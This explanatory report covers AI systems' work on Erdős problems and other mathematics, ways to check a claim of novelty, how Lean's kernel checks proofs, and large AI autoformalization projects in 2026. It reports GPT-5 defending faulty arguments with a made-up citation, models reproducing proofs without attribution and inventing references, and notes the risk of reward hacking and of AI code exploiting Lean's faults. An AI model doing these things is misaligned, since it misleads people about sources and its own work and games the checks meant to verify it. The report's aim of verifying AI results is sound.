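Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, compares the proof with earlier work. The proof depends on Ernst Kummer's theorem that a prime p divides Cₘ as many times as there are carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to 12 takes two carries, so 3 divides C₅ = 252 exactly twice. The proof finds values of m that produce many carries in all the relevant bases at once. Carl Pomerance had already used carries to show that, for any fixed k, m + k divides Cₘ for almost every m.

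Pomerance has since shown that the same methods also solve problem 728. Tao still credits the AI solution as the first to address the problem explicitly. In an earlier post, he pointed out that people had only worked out what Erdős probably meant in the previous few months, which helps explain why nobody had published a solution. The failed literature search is therefore weak evidence of how hard the problem was.

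### Nine new solutions become four

In DeepMind's study of 700 problems, Feng and colleagues at one point believed that Aletheia had been the first to solve nine of them, but the final number was four. The count fell as they searched the literature, again after they sent the solutions privately to outside experts, and once more after they published the paper. None of these drops came from a mathematical error. The table shows how they classified the 13 successes.

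| What the team concluded | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia gave the first known solution | 652, 1051 | 2 |
| Aletheia gave the first known solution to one part | 654, 1040 | 2 |
| Aletheia found its own solution, but an earlier one existed | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 4 |
| Aletheia identified a solution already in the literature | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 5 |

The team found, unexpectedly, that tracing earlier solutions was harder than checking the proofs. For problem 1089, the earlier solution was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known they were answering Erdős. For problem 659, most of the argument was in a 2014 blog post.

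Even the four remaining solutions are modest. Feng and colleagues think none would make a research paper on its own, and problem 652 follows immediately from published results. They think it plausible that people had already proved all four but hadn't thought them worth publishing. This would also explain why AI solutions to Erdős problems have so often repeated old work, which in their experience is very unusual for human mathematicians. In January 2026, Tao similarly observed that the solutions AI systems found entirely alone were short and mostly standard, and that in many cases someone then found a very similar earlier proof.

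In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that people could at first laugh off many AI "solutions" because the answers were already in the literature. By May 2026, however, the model had given him what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour, and the unit distance result followed two weeks later.

The two companies' searches also show that a single failed search is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. OpenAI's search covered every problem listed as open in October 2025. Two months later, DeepMind's project led to the discovery of earlier solutions to nine more problems, most of which were probably already on the site when OpenAI searched.

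### Proofs reproduced without their source

Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for a model reproducing material from its training data without attribution. The proof may be correct, but its real author gets no credit and the model looks more inventive than it was.

They suspect that this happened with problem 1089. Aletheia's reasoning log never shows it opening the 1981 paper that contains the answer, but the paper's sequel, which has almost the same authors and title, appears in the log many times. Aletheia may have learned the result in training, though the log is not enough to prove it.

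In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe a case where the match was exact. Their question, from coding theory, can be stated in terms of graphs. Given n points, how many graphs do you need so that, for every set of two or more points, at least one graph has an odd number of lines inside the set? For three points, a single triangle is enough. For four, one graph isn't enough, because it would need a line between every pair, and that puts six lines, an even number, inside the full set.

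GPT-5 at first kept giving about n as the answer and defended it with faulty arguments, one of which cited an online question and answer that did not exist. When challenged, it gave an elegant, correct proof that at least ⌊n/2⌋ graphs are needed. Guruswami and Gopalan then found a construction showing that this number is always enough, and were excited to have an exact answer to a question that had interested them for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as Alon's. In a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when they asked whether it knew anything about the question.

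Cases like this make it hard to judge what an AI system has done, even when its proof is correct. Epoch AI lists this among the weaknesses of announced AI results, because it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and so in the training data.

### How to check a claim of novelty

These cases suggest an order of work for anyone who has a correct proof and wants to know whether the result is new.

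1. Find the original question. Read the papers in which it appeared, any later versions, and the comments on its web page and those of related problems. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for problem 935 was already in a comment he had left on problem 367.

2. Search for the mathematics instead of the problem's name or number. Open a new session with a model, give it the bare statement, and ask for a published solution even if a website calls the problem open. Then repeat the search with a more general statement, with special cases, and with the main lemma of the proof. Ask how other fields would phrase the result. When Nikita Zhivotovskiy did this with a new theorem in geometry, GPT-5 pointed to a paper from 2000 on optimisation with several goals. The paper looked irrelevant until he worked through its proof. Include theses, blogs,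 competition archives and papers in other languages.

3. Open every reference and check that its definitions and assumptions match. Models can also get the details of a real source wrong. For problem 1105 Aletheia invented publication details for a paper that was still unpublished. GPT-5 Pro once gave Gowers a reference that he could not find, and when he complained it gave him a highly relevant paper under the wrong authors' names.

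4. Ask people before announcing anything. The authors of the closest earlier papers are the best placed to recognise their own methods, as Pomerance did with problem 728. After that, post the question on a forum where specialists will see it. Some of the most useful corrections to AI claims about Erdős problems have come from KoishiChan and other users of Bloom's site.

5. Search the model's reasoning log for any earlier solution. Look for pages it opened and for the names of authors, papers and unusual terms. Compare the date of the earlier solution with the model's training cutoff. Van Doorn's comment appeared after the cutoff, and the log showed that Aletheia had not opened the page, so Feng and colleagues classified its solution as an independent rediscovery. If the earlier solution is older than the cutoff, a clean log rules out only that the model looked it up during that run.

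6. Say what was found, where people searched and when. If the model located a paper, write that it "found a published solution" and name the paper. If it produced its own proof of a known result, call that a rediscovery. For problem 728, a fair claim would have been: "As of January 2026 we know of no earlier solution to this version of the problem, but the method is close to Pomerance's." Publish unsuccessful searches as well. Bloom and Tao began posting theirs on the problem pages, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that no solution is likely to be in the published literature. If someone later finds an earlier proof, correct the claim in the paper itself, as Feng and colleagues did for problem 935.

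## How Lean checks a proof

People and AI graders can miss an error in a step that looks routine, but Lean's kernel checks every step. It does this by type checking, which programmers have long used to catch simpler mistakes.

### Statements as types

Programming languages sort data into types. In Lean, the number 3 has the type `Nat`, short for natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and text has the type `String`. Functions have types too, so a function that takes a `Nat` and returns its double, also a `Nat`, has the type `Nat → Nat`. Lean accepts `double 10` because 10 is a `Nat`, and rejects `double "hello"` because `"hello"` is a `String`. This check requires no information about what the program is for.

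Lean applies the same check to mathematics by treating a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term, or object, of that type. Just as "3 : Nat" means that 3 is a natural number, "h : p" means that h is a proof of the statement p. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook on Lean's website, suggests that readers who find this strange can think of it as a coding trick in which the type for a true statement has a term and the type for a false statement has none. Writing down a term of the type therefore shows that the statement is true.

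What a proof looks like depends on the form of the statement:

| Statement | In symbols | What a proof consists of |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | p ∧ q | A proof of p paired with a proof of q |
| If p, then q | p → q | A function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
| Every number n has property P | ∀ n, P n | A function that takes any number n and returns a proof that n has the property |
| Some number n has property P | ∃ n, P n | A particular number, with a proof that it has the property |

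### A short proof and its term

The statement "if p and q, then q and p" is obvious, but a formal proof still has to derive it. One way to write the proof in Lean is as a list of commands:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

The top line names the theorem and states it. Prop is the type of statements, so p and q can be any statements, and h is a proof of p ∧ q. The commands have to prove q ∧ p, the part after the last single colon.

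As the author types, Lean displays the goals that remain. At the start there is one goal, q ∧ p. The rule And.intro combines a proof of one statement with a proof of another, so applying it replaces that goal with two smaller ones, q and p. And.right extracts the second half of h, which is a proof of q, and "exact" tells Lean that this is exactly what the goal needs. The last command does the same for p with the first half of h. No goals remain, and Lean has assembled this term:

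```
And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The term splits h and rejoins its halves in the opposite order. An author can also type the term directly. *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), gives this proof in three styles, all of which produce the same term.

### Following the kernel

The kernel doesn't need the commands. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, it works out what the term proves and compares the result with the statement of the theorem. For this example it starts with h and works outwards:

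| Part of the term | What it proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| h | p ∧ q | The theorem assumes it |
| And.right h | q | And.right turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of b |
| And.left h | p | And.left turns a proof of "a and b" into a proof of a |
| The whole term | q ∧ p | And.intro turns a proof of a and a proof of b into a proof of "a and b" |

The last row matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. Whenever the term applies a rule, the kernel also checks that the input has the type the rule requires. If h were a proof of "p or q", And.right could not take it as input, and the check would fail at the second row.

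Now suppose the author forgets to swap the halves and writes And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h). Each step is still legitimate, but Lean rejects the term because it proves p ∧ q rather than q ∧ p. A human reader might let this pass because "p and q" and "q and p" obviously mean the same thing, but the proof cannot assume what the theorem is supposed to establish.

The kernel counts two expressions as the same if it can get from one to the other by calculating or by replacing a term with its definition. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by Lean's creator, gives an example that depends on this. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd consists of a value for k and a proof that the equation holds. With k = 1, Lean calculates 2 × 1 + 1, gets 3, and accepts the proof. With k = 2, the proof would have to show that 3 equals 5, so Lean rejects it. A rejection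 means that the proof fails, but the theorem may still be true, as it is here.

### Tactics search and the kernel decides

Commands such as "apply" and "exact" are called tactics. Those two each carry out a single step, but other tactics are programs that search for a proof automatically. One of them, grind, combines several methods of deriving new facts from known ones, and de Moura gives an example in which a single call to it replaced 40 lines.

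A tactic can contain thousands of lines of code and many bugs, but nobody has to trust it, because it must produce a term that the kernel checks like any other. A faulty tactic may waste an author's time, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

A tactic's failure can also expose a mistake. De Moura's slides describe an example from Terence Tao's formalisation of one of his own papers, in which linarith, a tactic for simple inequalities, could not complete a step. The step needed n − 3 to be greater than 0, but Tao had assumed only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. He added a footnote to the published paper. A failure is only a hint, however, because a tactic may be unable to prove a true statement.

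The kernel's developers keep it small because it is the only part that has to be right. The standard kernel, written in C++, has about 8,000 lines according to Freer and Subramanian, and an independently written one has fewer than 5,000. Both are short enough for a specialist to read. A kernel can still contain errors, which is one reason for having more than one.

Mathlib is about 300 times as long as the standard kernel. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives Mathlib's size as 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. If a new proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, the term refers to the theorem by name. The kernel has already checked that theorem, so it only looks up the statement. How the theorem was proved makes no difference. In fact,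 the kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

Mathlib still has gaps. In March 2026 de Moura estimated that it needed fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. But a definition is of little use without theorems about it. Freer and Subramanian say that, as of the same month, research projects routinely had to add background theory before they could even state their main theorem in Lean. Adding this background can take more work than the theorem itself.

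### Axioms and "sorry"

A proof has to start somewhere. Besides the rules built into the kernel, most of mathlib relies on three axioms:

- **Propositional extensionality.** If two statements imply each other, they are equal, and either can replace the other anywhere. With this axiom, p ∧ q equals q ∧ p, but only after someone has proved that each implies the other.
- **Quotient soundness.** Mathematicians often build new objects by treating different old ones as the same. For example, they can represent an integer by a pair of natural numbers (a, b) that stands for a − b. The pairs (5, 2) and (4, 1) both represent 3, because 5 + 1 = 2 + 4, and the axiom makes them equal as integers.
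- **Choice.** If a type has at least one member, this axiom supplies one without specifying which. It also gives Lean the usual rule that every statement is either true or false, which proofs by contradiction need.

The proof of and_swap uses none of them.

Authors can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are true. Lean's reference manual shows the danger by declaring a false statement as an axiom and using it to prove that 2 = 5. The command "#print axioms", followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used to prove earlier theorems it relies on. An unfamiliar name in that list means the proof depends on an extra assumption.

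The list also exposes unfinished proofs. The word "sorry" closes any goal without proving it, so an author can outline a long argument, check whether the pieces fit together, and prove them later. If "sorry" replaced the last line of and_swap, Lean would accept the file but warn that the theorem uses "sorry". AI systems are well suited to filling these gaps. For the combinatorics paper *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026), the researchers left "sorry" in their files and had Harmonic's Aristotle look for the missing proofs.

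A "sorry" in an earlier theorem is easy to overlook. Lean's editor puts a blue double tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, and according to Lean's manual, the tick appears even if the proof relies on an unfinished theorem. In that case, the command "#print axioms" lists an axiom called sorryAx. The command also shows whether a proof relies on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, for a calculation. These checks are enough to catch honest mistakes. For AI-generated code that nobody has reviewed, the manual recommends stricter checks, because such code may exploit faults in the software.

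### What the logic rests on

Even a perfect kernel would be useless if its rules led to contradictions. Mathematicians take this possibility seriously because it has happened before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then by definition it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

Hales describes two remedies that mathematicians proposed within the decade. Ernst Zermelo restricted which sets exist, and his axioms grew into ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians regard as their foundation. Russell's remedy was type theory, which makes the paradoxical set impossible to write down. Lean uses a modern descendant, the calculus of inductive constructions, in which types themselves have types, arranged in levels. Each level belongs to the one above it, so no level can contain itself.

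The two foundations are closely related. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate between set theory and a form of type theory much like Lean's. To match Lean's levels, however, set theory needs inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro cites his earlier proof that Lean's logic is free of contradictions as long as ZFC is still free of them when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is added. He cautions that this proof does not apply directly to the current version, Lean 4, which has extra features. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of them.

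Bresolin and Mamino point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that freedom from contradiction is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC contains a contradiction", even though that axiom is then false. Someone who relies on Lean therefore needs to know that set theory would also prove Lean's theorems.

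Bresolin and Mamino show that a statement of second-order arithmetic, the part of mathematics concerned with natural numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. They have checked one direction of their argument in Lean. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It can be stated in Lean as the claim that for every a there is some b such that neither a + b nor a + b + 2 is a product of two numbers greater than 1. A Lean proof of that claim should therefore convince anyone who accepts that these cardinals exist. The result does not cover statements about all functions on the real numbers.

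Some questions that ordinary set theory (ZFC) leaves open also stay open in Lean. For example, neither ZFC nor Lean with its three standard axioms can prove or refute the continuum hypothesis, which Carneiro and Paz (2024) discuss. Feng and colleagues needed this hypothesis as an extra assumption to repair Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 75.

A mathematician who doubts that inaccessible cardinals exist has a more awkward problem. In Buzzard and Rute (2025), Kevin Buzzard insists that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not use them. But Buzzard's own Lean version will use a theory as strong as one that includes them, and it is hard to show that a particular Lean proof could do without them because levels of types appear everywhere. Few people checking an AI's proof need to worry about this, since an ordinary mistake in an informal argument is far more likely to produce a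 false theorem.

### Why this suits AI

The kernel accepts or rejects a proof based only on the term, the statement, and the definitions and axioms behind them. Clear writing and a confident tone, which can mislead AI graders and human readers, have no effect on it. A proof the kernel accepts is equally good whether it came from an unreliable model or a Fields Medalist. Freer and Subramanian compare this to certificates in cryptography, where a small trusted program can check an answer even if an enormous, untrustworthy program produced it.

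The difference matters most when nearly all attempts are wrong. In the earlier example with 20 correct proofs among 1,000, the AI grader passed 196 wrong ones. If all 1,000 had been Lean proofs of the right statement, a sound kernel would have passed only the 20 correct ones.

Lean also gives developers a clear signal for training. *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance Seed AI4Math, 2025) describes a model that received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted its proof and 0 otherwise. The paper argues that training on informal proofs is much harder, because even people struggle to check every step. Reward hacking is still a risk, and de Moura quotes Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". Kernel faults that an honest author would never come across therefore matter more when a model in training writes the proofs.

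### Writing Lean or writing prose

The 2025 IMO allowed a direct comparison between AI systems that wrote proofs in Lean and those that wrote them in ordinary prose. The Lean systems Aristotle, from Harmonic, and Seed-Prover, from ByteDance, solved five of the six problems, as did the prose systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Aristotle in fact used both kinds of reasoning. *Aristotle* (The Harmonic Team, 2025) describes the following cycle:

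1. Write an informal proof of the theorem.
2. Break it into lemmas, or small intermediate results, with very short proofs.
3. Translate the statements of the lemmas into Lean, and correct any errors that Lean reports.
4. Search for a formal proof of each lemma, then of the theorem.
5. If the theorem is still unproved, keep the lemmas that worked, add new ones and return to step 3.

The informal proof could contain gaps, and some of the translated lemmas were usually wrong. These flaws did no harm, because a false lemma could not be proved and the final answer had to be complete.

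The search in step 4 resembles a chess program's. At each goal the system can choose among tactics and needs only one that works. If a tactic splits the goal into several, as "apply And.intro" did, the system must prove all of them. It therefore picks the tactic that looks most promising and starts with the hardest of the resulting goals, so that a hopeless approach fails early. It also tries to disprove each goal so that it can abandon false ones.

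Seed-Prover wrote whole proofs instead, starting with lemmas, and revised them in response to Lean's error messages. With revision, it solved one problem from the 2022 IMO using the equivalent of at most 256 complete attempts, compared with 8,192 without it. For the hardest problems, it proposed about 5,000 conjectures, tried to prove or disprove each one, and used the best of the proven results in the main proof. Two of the 2025 problems needed this process, which could take days. That may be why the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, credits Seed-Prover with a silver medal in its timeline, although five solutions were enough for gold.

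Neither company used Lean for the geometry problem. *Seed-Prover* explains that Lean did not support geometry well enough. Both systems had geometry programs that are separate from Lean but also check each deduction. Once a person had written the problem in its language, ByteDance's program solved it in two seconds. Lean's kernel therefore checked only four of each system's five solutions.

For those four, nobody had to argue about how strictly to mark a gap, because Harmonic published its formal solutions and anyone with a computer could run them through Lean. The informal systems' solutions needed markers, which led to a dispute over who had the authority to award the scores. However, a model writing in Lean can use only theorems that somebody has already formalised or that it can formalise itself, while a model writing prose can cite any theorem in the literature.

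That restriction matters little at an olympiad, where the problems require no research papers, but it limited the formal systems in research. In December 2025, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) acknowledged that ByteDance's newer system could not yet make contributions comparable to those of human experts. New mathematics usually draws on many earlier papers, so the system would have had to find the right ones, build an argument on them, and translate the papers and the argument into Lean.

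Within a year AI systems had overcome much of this difficulty. According to the Lean FRO's timeline for 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine Erdős problems autonomously in May. In September, GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, and the proof has a Lean version. Many of the newest Lean proofs come from general-purpose models instead of specialised provers. De Moura describes one with no special training in theorem proving that rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, in Lean. It then proved that compressing and decompressing any file under a gigabyte recovers the original.

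Whether a model works in prose or in Lean has therefore become less important. It can look for an argument in prose, where it can draw on the whole literature, and then write the result in Lean so that nobody has to trust the prose. The Lean version has to include everything the prose left out, which for a research paper can run to hundreds of thousands of lines.

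## Translating long proofs into Lean

Mathematicians learned from the Kepler conjecture how much work such a translation takes. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a grocer's usual stack of oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined a very long written argument with computer calculations. The referees spent years on it and found no error, but they couldn't check all of it and would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct.

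Hales and his collaborators therefore wrote a formal proof in two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished it in 2014. Hales estimates that the work took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. That is roughly 100 lines per working day, and few theorems were worth such an effort. In August 2026, a group of AI agents translating Fermat's Last Theorem wrote 500,000 lines about every ten hours. Translation by AI is called autoformalization, and it follows much the same steps as translation by people.

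### Splitting the proof into lemmas

The first step is to break the proof into statements small enough to prove one at a time. In Fermat's Last Theorem, the goal is to prove that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An easy lemma reduces this to the cases where n is 4 or an odd prime, because every n above 2 is a multiple of one of these. A solution for n = 15, for example, would also give one for n = 5, because a¹⁵ + b¹⁵ = c¹⁵ can be written as (a³)⁵ + (b³)⁵ = (c³)⁵. Centuries ago, mathematicians proved the theorem for n = 3 and n = 4, so only the primes from 5 upwards remain.

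Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the rest of the argument, which assumes a solution for such a prime p and derives a contradiction:

1. Use the solution to build a particular curve, the Frey curve.
2. Show, with a theorem of Barry Mazur, that an algebraic object attached to the curve (its "mod p representation") does not break into smaller pieces.
3. Show that the curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. Andrew Wiles proved this part, with help from Richard Taylor.
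4. Use a theorem of Kenneth Ribet to pass to a modular form of a much simpler kind.
5. Show that no modular form of that kind exists.

Each of these is a large theorem that splits into hundreds or thousands of smaller ones. Around 2020, people split them by hand in a "blueprint", a document that lists every lemma and the lemmas it depends on. Kevin Buzzard began a Lean project on Fermat's Last Theorem at Imperial College London in 2024, and the blueprint for its first phase alone is 86 pages long. Leonardo de Moura told the Simons Foundation that the mathematician in such a project is almost a program manager, who designs the overall structure while people around the world fill in the missing parts. The work could be quick when the background theory was already formalised. A team led by Terence Tao formalised the main result of a 33-page paper in three weeks, according to a post quoted in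 MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*.

AI agents need a shared plan too. Anthropic reports that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) that keeps a graph of theorem statements and shows which ones each proof uses.

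### Statements, missing theory and proofs

Next, someone has to state each lemma in Lean. A false lemma wastes the effort of everyone who tries to prove it, and a lemma that is slightly too weak won't be enough to prove the next step. People used to write these statements. In Anthropic's run, they wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, and the agents wrote the rest. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones.

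One of these checks concerned the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15. The agent needed to know which points on it have rational coordinates, and it tested (5, 9) and (5, −10). At x = 5 the right-hand side is 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90, and 9² + 9 and (−10)² − 10 are both 90. The agent relied on the published literature for the fact that the only other rational point is the one at infinity. Citing that result is enough when deciding whether a lemma is worth attempting, but the Lean proof still has to establish that there are no other points.

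Checking the statements can also reveal errors in the source. Buzzard describes an example in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. He had two AI models write an exposition of some algebra he needed. He read it without noticing an error, then gave it to a company called Logos to formalise. The next day the company reported that one claim was false and supplied a counterexample.

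The third step, filling in theory that mathlib lacks, is often the largest. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture depends on a theorem from number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had formalised the new part of the argument, which shows that the old theorem implies the counterexample. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* presents the problem as a test for the company's proving system. But the old theorem itself needs global class field theory, a subject from the early twentieth century, and in 2025 Buzzard thought formalising it was a fantasy.

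On 26 June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to write a complete Lean version that assumes nothing beyond the axioms. It has 1.2 million lines and took three weeks to write. An earlier version that assumed two published theorems has 14,831 lines. Different systems produced the two versions, so the comparison is rough, but nearly all the extra length must be background theory.

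Once the statements are in place, many people or agents can prove lemmas at the same time, because using a lemma in Lean requires only its statement. Prove2Me therefore stores statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. The agents' estimates of the remaining work were often wrong. On the fourth day, one of them noticed that a lemma estimated to take a few days depended on Ribet's theorem, which was estimated to take months. On the fifth morning, the estimate in the plan for the rest of Mazur's argument was still one to three weeks, but the agents finished it that evening.

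The last step is shortening the code, which Lean users call golfing. It removes repeated arguments and replaces long ones with calls to the library, so the result compiles faster and is easier to reuse. Mathlib contributors do this routinely, and reviewers insist on it. AI-written proofs often appear before anyone has shortened them.

### From the prime number theorem to Fermat

According to Hales, autoformalization became practical in 2026. The first milestone on his list came slightly earlier, in September 2025, when the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem. The theorem says that the ratio of the number of primes up to x to x/ln x approaches 1 as x grows. Hales calls the formalization only a "quasi-autoformalization" because people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. The table shows how quickly the projects grew.

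| Date | What the AI translated | Who ran the project | Size and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | Math Inc. | With human help when the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook (not in Lean) | Josef Urban | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | Best packing of spheres in 24 dimensions | Math Inc. | About 500,000 lines, later cut to 200,000 |
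| May 2026 | Large part of 26 textbooks | Meta | Not given |
| June 2026 | Unit distance counterexample | Boris Alexeev, OpenAI | 1.2 million lines in three weeks |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 2026 | Original Poincaré conjecture | FrenzyMath | Mostly within half a month |

The March result is the same kind of theorem as the Kepler conjecture, but in 24 dimensions instead of three. Math Inc. announced it about a week after finishing the eight-dimensional case. The first version was about as long as Hales's, but the two proofs are very different, so the comparison with 20 work-years shows only that the work now takes far less labour.

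FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) illustrates how much longer a proof becomes when people write out the details. Grigori Perelman's three preprints of 2002 and 2003 total fewer than 70 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian expanded them into a book of more than 500 pages, and the Lean version mainly follows the book.

The final version of the Fermat's Last Theorem proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Around 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are software-generated boilerplate. Comparator, a Lean tool that checks a proof against a trusted version of the statement, confirmed that the theorem matched the statement already in mathlib. The agents had substantial existing work to build on, including a detailed 1995 exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and an earlier one. It is also easier to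 translate a proof that experts have understood for thirty years than a new one, which may contain a false lemma that nobody has noticed.

Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Nobody doubted the theorem, but he was impressed that AI could now formalise so much theory at once.

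### Compiling thirteen million lines

A Lean proof isn't verified until someone compiles it, which means running Lean on every file so that the tactics produce their terms and the kernel checks them. A short proof can be compiled without special equipment. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a counterexample to a question that Alexander Grothendieck had asked 60 years earlier. In a group with n elements, combining any element with itself n times gives the identity, and Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for more general objects called group schemes. One AI model had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails, and another had formalised the proof in four hours.

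Buzzard had refused to read the twelve-page informal proof. The Lean file had 1,076 lines, but he needed less than five minutes on his laptop to confirm that its statement used only concepts from mathlib, that the statement matched his colleague's claim, and that the proof compiled.

When Anthropic sent Buzzard the 13 million lines on Fermat, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He recounts in Xena that he told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. A check that needs such a machine is less open than one that works on a laptop, because only a few people have the equipment to repeat it, although anyone can rent a large machine for a few hours.

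The Lean proof that has taken the most computing time to build so far may be one that theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on 13 November. Its 240 million lines took 240,000 processor-hours on a supercomputer, or about 27 years on a single processor. It proves the Riemann hypothesis only up to height 10⁸, which mathematicians had long since confirmed by ordinary computation. A week later, a 17-million-line proof by Levent Alpöge covered every height.

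### Who checked the proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the theorem, a flow under a smooth outside force can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that the company's agents reached the solution in 88 hours. OpenAI released a Lean version at the same time as the announcement, but it is unclear whether anyone outside the company had written the formal statement or run the code by then. The public argument was mostly about credit, which a Lean check cannot settle. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports rumours about where the proof came from, all of which OpenAI denied.

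Alpöge used the mathlib community's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that this is true only of the hypothesis itself. Alpöge's release also proves a version for related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, and it uses its own statements for those.

The code was public, so anyone with enough memory could run it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on 20 November, the day of the release, and about an hour and a half later Lean's kernel had rechecked every compiled file without rejecting any. Sutherland also exported the finished proof as a single 62-gigabyte file and ran independently written checkers on it. One took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds on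 64. Checking the exported terms is much faster than compiling because the tactics' search doesn't have to be repeated.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model helped write the proof. The result doesn't depend on Claude Code, because the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same export file. Their statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, found that the kernel was still running on the full export the next morning, because it uses only one thread. This discrepancy hardly matters, since the same kernel had already accepted all the files one by one.

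The latest of these results is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, in papers dated 4 December. A four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. The conjecture was that any smooth space that matches this sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, which is a stronger requirement. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs the points of a line with one another continuously in both directions. The reverse function, the cube root, is not smooth at 0 because it has a vertical tangent there. The line has other pairings that are smooth both ways, but a counterexample to the conjecture must have no such pairing with the sphere. OpenAI's model constructed a space that meets this condition.

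*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) says that OpenAI supplied the formal statement, adapting it from one in mathlib. The release has 327,902 lines, about a fiftieth of the length of the Riemann proof. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that OpenAI had not run Lean or comparator when it added the code to its public collection. GeekRadar cites a public build, run soon afterwards by someone else, in which Lean accepted the theorem with only the standard axioms and no unfinished steps. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had read the statement and searched the files for suspicious commands but had not yet compiled them.

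The Lean theorem covers only the existence of one such sphere, whereas the six papers, which total about 465 pages, also claim that there are infinitely many. The lead paper also proves the main result by a different method from the Lean version. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind that method before turning to Lean, was delighted by this argument but noted that it had no formal proof, "so maybe it is nonsense!" In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) has published a blueprint for a formal proof and invites readers to use their own AI systems to work on it.

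### What a translation costs

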